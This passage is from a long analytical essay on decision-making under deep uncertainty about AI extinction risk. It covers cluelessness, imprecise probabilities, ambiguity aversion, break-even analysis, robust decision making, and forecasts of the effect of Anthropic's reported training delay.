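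DiGiovanni replies that a gambler who doesn't know how a die will land can still describe all six results and say what each is worth. Nobody can do that for a catch-all covering unforeseen outcomes, so any precise value for it is arbitrary. This describes the problem fairly but doesn't show how much it matters. A business entering a new market also faces outcomes it cannot describe, yet we usually think it still has grounds for some decisions. DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness affects ordinary decisions too, but holds that two acts become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks this is rare in everyday life and normal when the whole future is at stake.

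MacAskill and Nate Soares have suggested that the unknown effects should cancel out. On this view, if we have no idea whether the consequences we have overlooked favour an act or count against it, we can treat them as zero on average and decide by the rest. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way these effects point is no reason to think they balance. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. This discovery should probably change what they expect from the considerations they have still not thought of, but it is unclear how. Campaigners may tend to notice whatever favours action, in which case more bad news is likely. Or they may be unusually cautious and notice dangers first, in which case the remaining considerations are more likely to be favourable.

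Robi Rahman, a reader, thought this refuted cluelessness, because if new discoveries reveal which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests several biases in different directions, and that nobody knows what correction they add up to. He is right that this differs from having no evidence at all, and his point refutes the claim that the unknowns must balance exactly. But someone could still use zero as a working estimate of their net effect while admitting that it could be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a weakly supported guess can justify a choice.

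### Fragile guesses

Lewis thinks it can. He distinguishes credences by how much further thought would probably change them. Nobody will ever work out whether helping the old lady makes a future hurricane more or less likely, so an even chance is a resilient estimate and there is no point in studying the question. A credence about whether economic growth is good for the far future is fragile, because a month of research might change it considerably. On his account, complex cluelessness is a reason to investigate such questions, since their answers would change the estimated value of bednets far more than a slightly better estimate of child deaths would. In the meantime, he would act on his best guess, which is that bednets are better than Make-A-Wish.

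Lewis's evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017, he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018. He knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved, and someone with imprecise probabilities might have refused to compare the two sides of a bet. No referendum was scheduled. Across all his forecasts, his average Brier score is about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. Lewis argues that if hasty guesses about politics are better than chance, guesses about the far future may be too, and that even a slight advantage is a reason to follow them.

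DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record is weak evidence in favour of our intuitions. But he points out that nobody has ever checked an intuition about the total consequences of an act, and that such intuitions may reflect which ideas are interesting or popular rather than what is true. He sees no principled way to weigh the forecasting record against these biases.

The forecasting record is less relevant than Lewis suggests. Political forecasters learn the answers to their questions and can correct themselves. They also usually predict whether an event will happen, not whether one small act makes the next billion years better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy over two or three years was not clearly related to their estimates of extinction by 2100. But DiGiovanni's reply sets a high standard. Someone with a faint reason to trust a guess, and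 no particular reason to think it misleading, does not obviously need an exact account of every possible bias before acting on it.

Further research may not solve this problem either. Suppose more study would lead someone to a project that is better than doing nothing but incomparable with what they would have done anyway. Under DiGiovanni's rule, they then have no impartial reason to do the study. He thinks it plausible that much more evidence and better theories would let us compare some acts, but that both would be very hard to get.

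### Swapping vouchers

Another objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can lose money for nothing. Suppose a donor cannot compare AI control research with a campaign to pause AI, and holds a voucher that gives $1,000 to the research. Someone offers to swap it for a $1,000 voucher for the campaign, and the donor agrees because they have no reason to refuse. The same person then offers to swap that for a $990 voucher for the research. A $10 loss is too small to make the options comparable, so the donor may agree again. They would then have $10 less for the research than they started with.

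The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made a similar argument in 2022. DiGiovanni replies that such arguments assume a principle he calls decision-tree separability, roughly that the choices someone has already made should not affect what they choose next. He finds this principle much less plausible than his own normative premise. His reply seems right for the vouchers, because incomparability permits the second exchange but does not require it, and a donor who remembers the original voucher can refuse. Also, neither the objection nor the fact that the donor has to choose something shows whether the research or the campaign has better consequences.

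Some critics, including Mogensen, have suggested that some acts obviously do more good than others, so any argument that denies this must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it. DiGiovanni answers that we cannot perceive an act's total consequences directly, so our confidence in such a judgment can be no greater than our confidence in the calculation behind it.

### Seventy-six essays

In June 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum invited people to refute the argument. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a critique "decisive enough to move the debate". *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that 76 essays were submitted. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld the large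 one, which remains open, because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

That outcome is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because Mogensen had already defended a similar conclusion, and DiGiovanni wrote the argument and credits Clifton with some of its key points. The winning essays are more informative than the decision about the large prize.

In a prize-winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities but denies that they make every act incomparable with every other. Suppose one programme saves 40 people for certain, another saves 100 if some theory is true, and a third saves 100 if it is false. The probability that the theory is true ranges from 10% to 90%. Neither risky programme beats the safe one under every probability in that range. But tossing a coin to choose between them saves an expected 50 people whatever the probability, which is better than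 the safe programme's 40. Thornley shows that, under standard assumptions, any act that is best under none of the distributions loses in this way to some random mixture of other acts. He recommends ruling out such acts and choosing one that is uniquely best under some distribution.

He looks for acts to rule out by comparing them with slight variants. It is hard to believe that any amount of reflection would show that donating $5.00 to Make-A-Wish is better than donating $4.99 and better than donating $5.01. Clifton called the argument "really neat" but thought that being best under one distribution is very thin support for an act. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. Clifton would not let an act's being best under one distribution override other moral views.

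Magnus Vinding shared second place, with $1,500, for proposing that preferences should come in degrees. Under the maximality rule, a clear preference disappears if even one probability distribution ranks the options the other way. One of Vinding's measures takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by half the combined width of the ranges. In the donor example, the bednets range from −9 to 11 lives and the wish is worth 0.001, so the score is about 1/10, a weak preference for bednets. The score exceeds 1 only if the ranges do not overlap.

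This fits the way most people talk about uncertain choices, and it avoids the veto that Lewis complained about. But it makes the preference depend heavily on the ends of the ranges. If the evidence suggested that the bednets might raise the risk of extinction by slightly more than they might lower it, the preference could reverse. Clifton doubted that anyone can locate these ends well enough to tell whether one option is even preferable to some degree.

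### Setting aside what we cannot judge

The other second prize went to an essay on bracketing, which means leaving out of a decision any effects one is clueless about. A donor choosing between bednets and Make-A-Wish has no idea how the choice will affect people in a thousand years, but knows that bednets protect children from malaria now. A donor who brackets the distant effects therefore gives to bednets. DiGiovanni agrees that anyone who accepts this as an impartial justification should arguably prioritize near-term problems.

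It is less clear which effects to leave out. Suppose an act costs Ann one year of life. It also gives ten years to either Bo or Cy and takes five from the other, but we have no idea which of them will gain. We can't tell whether the act is good or bad for Bo, or for Cy, but together they are sure to gain five years. In "top-down" bracketing, we look for the largest group whose total we can judge. Here that is all three people, who together gain four years, so the act is right. In "bottom-up" bracketing, we consider each person separately. Ann is the only one we can judge the act's effect on, and it harms her, so the act is wrong.

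The prize-winning essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. The judges found this appealing but had doubts. Mogensen pointed out that the verdict can depend on how we identify the people affected. In the scenario he discusses, if we name whoever would have a well-being of 20 under one option, the other option is certain to be worse for the person with that name. DiGiovanni thought that moments in people's lives might be a better unit than whole people. He also doubts that the best-supported versions of bracketing will guide action at all. Bednets probably benefit some identifiable far-future people and harm others, so we would again have to weigh effects we cannot compare.

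If bracketing works, it need not dismiss extinction, because an extinction in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now. A safety project could still qualify if we have good reason to think it lowers this risk, but DiGiovanni's worked case casts doubt on whether we do. We would then have to compare the project with others only by how many existing people it would save. On Greaves and MacAskill's supposition about AI spending, it would cost about three times as much per life saved as bednets.

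## How can one decide without trusting a single number?

A donor who cannot say how well a safety project will work can use break-even analysis to find how well it would have to work to be worth its cost. The donor sets the net gain to zero and solves for the input that is hardest to estimate, instead of estimating every input and calculating the gain.

If survival is worth S and extinction E, a programme that costs c and lowers the chance of extinction by d breaks even when

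d = c / (S − E)

Suppose a policy costs the equivalent of 80,000 lives, and count only the eight billion people now alive. The policy pays if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 80,000 in eight billion, or 1 in 100,000. (Bostrom's 97% limit for launching superintelligence is a break-even point of the same kind.)

This can settle an argument between people who will never agree on P(doom). In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. To break even, the policy has to remove about 1/380 of the risk by the superforecaster's estimate, or 1/3,000 by the expert's. Both should support the policy if they expect it to remove 1% of the risk, and reject it if they expect it to remove only 0.01%. Their disagreement about the total risk matters only if the fraction they expect it to remove is between 1/3,000 and 1/380. Someone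 who puts the total risk below 1 in 100,000 should reject the policy however well it works.

The method still requires the hardest judgement, because nobody can observe a change in risk of 1 in 100,000. It also assumes that the policy lowers the risk. If a policy could either lower or raise the risk by 1 in 10,000, it breaks even when the chance that it lowers the risk is 55%. That is only slightly above 50%, but DiGiovanni would doubt that anyone has grounds for saying 55% instead of 45%.

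Estimating the cost also requires judgement. Eighty thousand lives correspond to $800 billion at the US government's value of a statistical life, but to only $320 million at the cost per life saved with bednets.

### Red, black and yellow

People who cannot settle on one probability can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) explains how to read one. An evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model gives inaccurate information at between 25% and 50% considers it at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. The paper also recommends rating the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. The rating is useful because a narrow range can come from careful measurement or from a lack of imagination.

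A follower of the expected-value rule would reduce the range to one number before deciding. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment in which many people do not behave this way. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People can win $100 by betting on the color of a ball drawn at random. Most would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

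No single probability for black can justify both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Yellow loses under both options in the first question and wins under both in the second, so it gives no reason to switch. People seem to dislike betting on unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. A person who dislikes betting on black can toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This gives them a one-third chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as for red. Defenders of ambiguity aversion can reply that this works only because someone offers a bet on each colour. A government considering a safety policy can rarely find another policy that succeeds in exactly the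 cases where the first one fails. Distrust of unknown odds is also sensible if whoever filled the urn might want the player to lose.

Even if ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, is rational, it does not consistently favor caution about AI. The danger of continuing to build more capable systems is ambiguous, but so are the effects of stopping. An ambiguity-averse donor may prefer bednets to AI safety research, while a citizen with the same attitude may want nobody to build superintelligence.

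### Worst cases

Several rules for choosing between options use the ends of a range. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI lies between 0.1% and 10%, and a government can do nothing, adopt a modest policy or adopt a strict one. The costs and effects in the table are invented. The last two columns give each option's expected loss, including its cost.

| Option | Cost, in lives | Effect on the risk | Loss if the risk is 0.1% | Loss if the risk is 10% |
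|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 8 million | 800 million |
| Modest policy | 80,000 | Removes 5% of it | 7.7 million | 760 million |
| Strict policy | 80 million | Removes half of it | 84 million | 480 million |

The modest policy is better than doing nothing throughout the range. The strict policy is better than the modest one only if the risk is above about 2.2%, a figure between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. Under the maximality rule, the government may therefore choose either policy.

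Maximin, which ranks options by their worst expected result, is more decisive. It favours the strict policy, whose worst expected loss is 480 million lives, compared with 760 million for the modest policy. But this choice depends entirely on the highest risk estimate in the range. If that estimate were 1% instead of 10%, maximin would favour the modest policy.

A less extreme rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results. In this example, the strict policy wins if the worst case gets more than about 21% of the weight. The weight is hard to justify, and choosing it here amounts to choosing a probability, since giving the worst case 21% of the weight has the same effect as setting the risk at 2.2%. A government therefore can't use the rule to avoid choosing a number.

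The rules give different results when a policy might backfire. Suppose the strict policy could drive development to less careful countries and raise the risk by a tenth. Its worst result is then a loss of 960 million lives, so maximin favours the modest policy. Hurwicz's rule also favours the modest policy, whatever the weight, because its best and worst cases are now both better. But both rules use only extreme outcomes, so they leave out the case where the risk is 10% and the strict policy works, in which it still saves 280 million more lives than the modest one.

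### Plans that can change

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems such as water supply in a changing climate. The method uses the whole range of assumptions. Analysts first decide what result would be acceptable. They then test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and redesign it to work under those conditions. They look for an option that gives acceptable results under most assumptions, even if it isn't the best option under any of them.

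In the example, the modest policy fails if the risk is high, and the strict one fails if it backfires or the risk is low. An analyst might therefore suggest adopting the modest policy now, preparing the strict one, and switching if new evidence puts the risk well above 2%. This plan costs little more than the modest policy alone, but it fails if the evidence comes too late, so the next step is to ask which warning signs would appear early enough.

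Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* in response to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked governments to help develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. They think slowing down might one day be necessary but are not sure its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues therefore propose measures that have few drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. Examples include giving the government more insight into automated research and developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. The government would also set thresholds in advance, and if AI research crossed one, companies would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

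When options are tested under many models, the models may rank them the same way even if their estimates differ. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models might give very different figures for yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. That order may be all one needs to choose a safeguard. However, the agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a mistake, and it cannot show whether even the best safeguard is worth its price.

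### Reasons that citizens can examine

Governments have another reason not to rely on one number. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must explain why, because the people who would have benefited from those models have to obey. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby has no such duty, since everyone else can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They regard a high P(doom) as such a belief, because neither past cases nor a reliable theory supports it. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

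They conclude that governments should prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, so they discuss at length why risk estimates might be too high and set aside why they might be too low.

The principle is a good objection to an official who cites only a number. It does not rule out restrictions, because an official can explain a break-even calculation. Citizens can examine the claim that a policy will lower the risk by more than 1 in 100,000, and the reasons for believing it, without accepting anybody's P(doom).

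A much stricter test is whether a policy would help even if the risk were negligible. It excludes even the modest policy in the table, which is not worth its cost if the risk is below 0.02%. Only policies with other benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks, pass it.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. If the risk is 10% and the strict policy works, a government that stops at the modest policy gives up an expected 280 million lives. Declining to restrict AI is also a bet, either that the risk is below 2.2% or that the restrictions would fail. The people exposed to the danger have not agreed to that bet, just as developers have not agreed to the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the benefits of strict policies are as speculative as the risk. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence about the policies,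 but not to ask for less evidence from people who say it is safe to continue.

### Writing catastrophes down

A range of estimates helps only if somebody has thought of the relevant dangers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a routine for finding them. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams start again. Each round identifies some possible catastrophes that nobody had imagined before.

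The calculation is a sum over kinds of event:

Expected yearly loss = Σ (events per year) × (average loss per event)

If a kind of attack happens on average once in 2,000 years and costs $500 billion, its expected cost is $250 million a year. An analyst who relies only on the historical record would put that cost at zero.

The precedent is an exercise for American insurers under a federal terrorism insurance programme. The government described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

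The exercise supports only half of the proposal, because the government asked insurers what the bomb would cost if it went off, not how likely that was. For AI, the probability is the more disputed number. Adding detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner on a given morning is practically zero, so the story has to represent a whole class of attacks, and someone has to decide how large that class is. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should keep a convincing story from raising its own estimate. Their case for the full process comes from a mathematical model in which it gives more complete estimates than history alone.

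Jackson and colleagues describe a set of models for estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, starting from historical data on attacks carried out without AI. The modellers then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. Experts translate AI systems' scores on hacking tests into these quantities, and a computer combines the estimates into a range for yearly damage. In these models, AI increases the danger of some attacks by making attackers more capable and of others by letting them attack more often. Defenders can use the models to find the step where a safeguard would help most.

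Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants also identified weaknesses in such models. Most treat the steps as unrelated, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Some modellers save time by asking language models to stand in for experts, which means relying on AI to judge the dangers of AI. The models also cover only the scenarios chosen for them, so their estimates of total risk tend to be too low. They are therefore better suited to comparing safeguards than to showing that a system is safe.

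Other researchers use scenarios without numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how a failure could spread, escape attempts to stop it and finally destroy humanity's capacity to recover. They do not estimate the probability of extinction. Their method can show which barriers a disaster would have to break through, and strengthening one of those barriers is often sensible whatever the total risk. But without numbers, it cannot show how much to spend on each.

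### Six weeks or two days?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic will use it to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

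The next day, the AI Futures Project gave a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The two descriptions are compatible because Amodei was comparing six weeks with companies' leads over one another, while Lifland was estimating how much the delay postpones dangerous AI, given that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

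To get from six weeks to two or three days, a modeller first needs to know when training would otherwise have started. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Its author still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

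The modeller also has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, how much progress depends on the delayed model, how much AI speeds up research, and what rivals will do. A slowdown in the United States might slow its rivals too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

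Some of these inputs are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has a parameter that controls whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this parameter could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

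An estimate of two or three days can be meaningful despite an uncertainty of 21 years, because it is the difference between two runs of a model, one with the delay and one without, and changing a parameter moves both dates. But the dates may not move equally, so a user should want to see the estimate recalculated with many parameter settings, as in robust decision making.

A break-even calculation shows how the figure could inform a decision. Suppose the delay lasts two and a half days, the risk of extinction is 10%, and each extra year of safety research removes a tenth of that risk. The delay then lowers the risk by about 7 in 100,000, which saves an expected 550,000 of the people now alive. But if advanced AI would prevent a fifth of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, postponing it would also lead to 85,000 deaths. The delay is clearly worthwhile on these assumptions, but not if the risk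 of extinction is 1%, because it would then save only 55,000 lives.

The length of the delay does not affect this verdict. A delay ten times as long would save ten times as many lives and lose ten times as many, so the break-even risk would stay at about 1.6%. The length matters when weighing losses that do not grow with it, such as losing customers or a lead over less careful rivals. A delay of two or three days would justify much smaller losses of this kind than a delay of six weeks would.

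The model is also useful for comparing proposals. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. According to Lifland, following this rule while AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider would postpone it by about two months. The comparison slightly favours the waiting periods, because it assumes that companies apply them repeatedly, whereas the training delay happens once. Still, if the model is roughly right, anyone who mainly wants more time should focus more on waiting periods than on one-off delays.

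Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. The estimate of two to three days doesn't settle their disagreement. It measures only time, so it leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal or better aligned, the delay could matter far more than the estimate suggests. The outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access can judge that better than anyone using a forecasting model.
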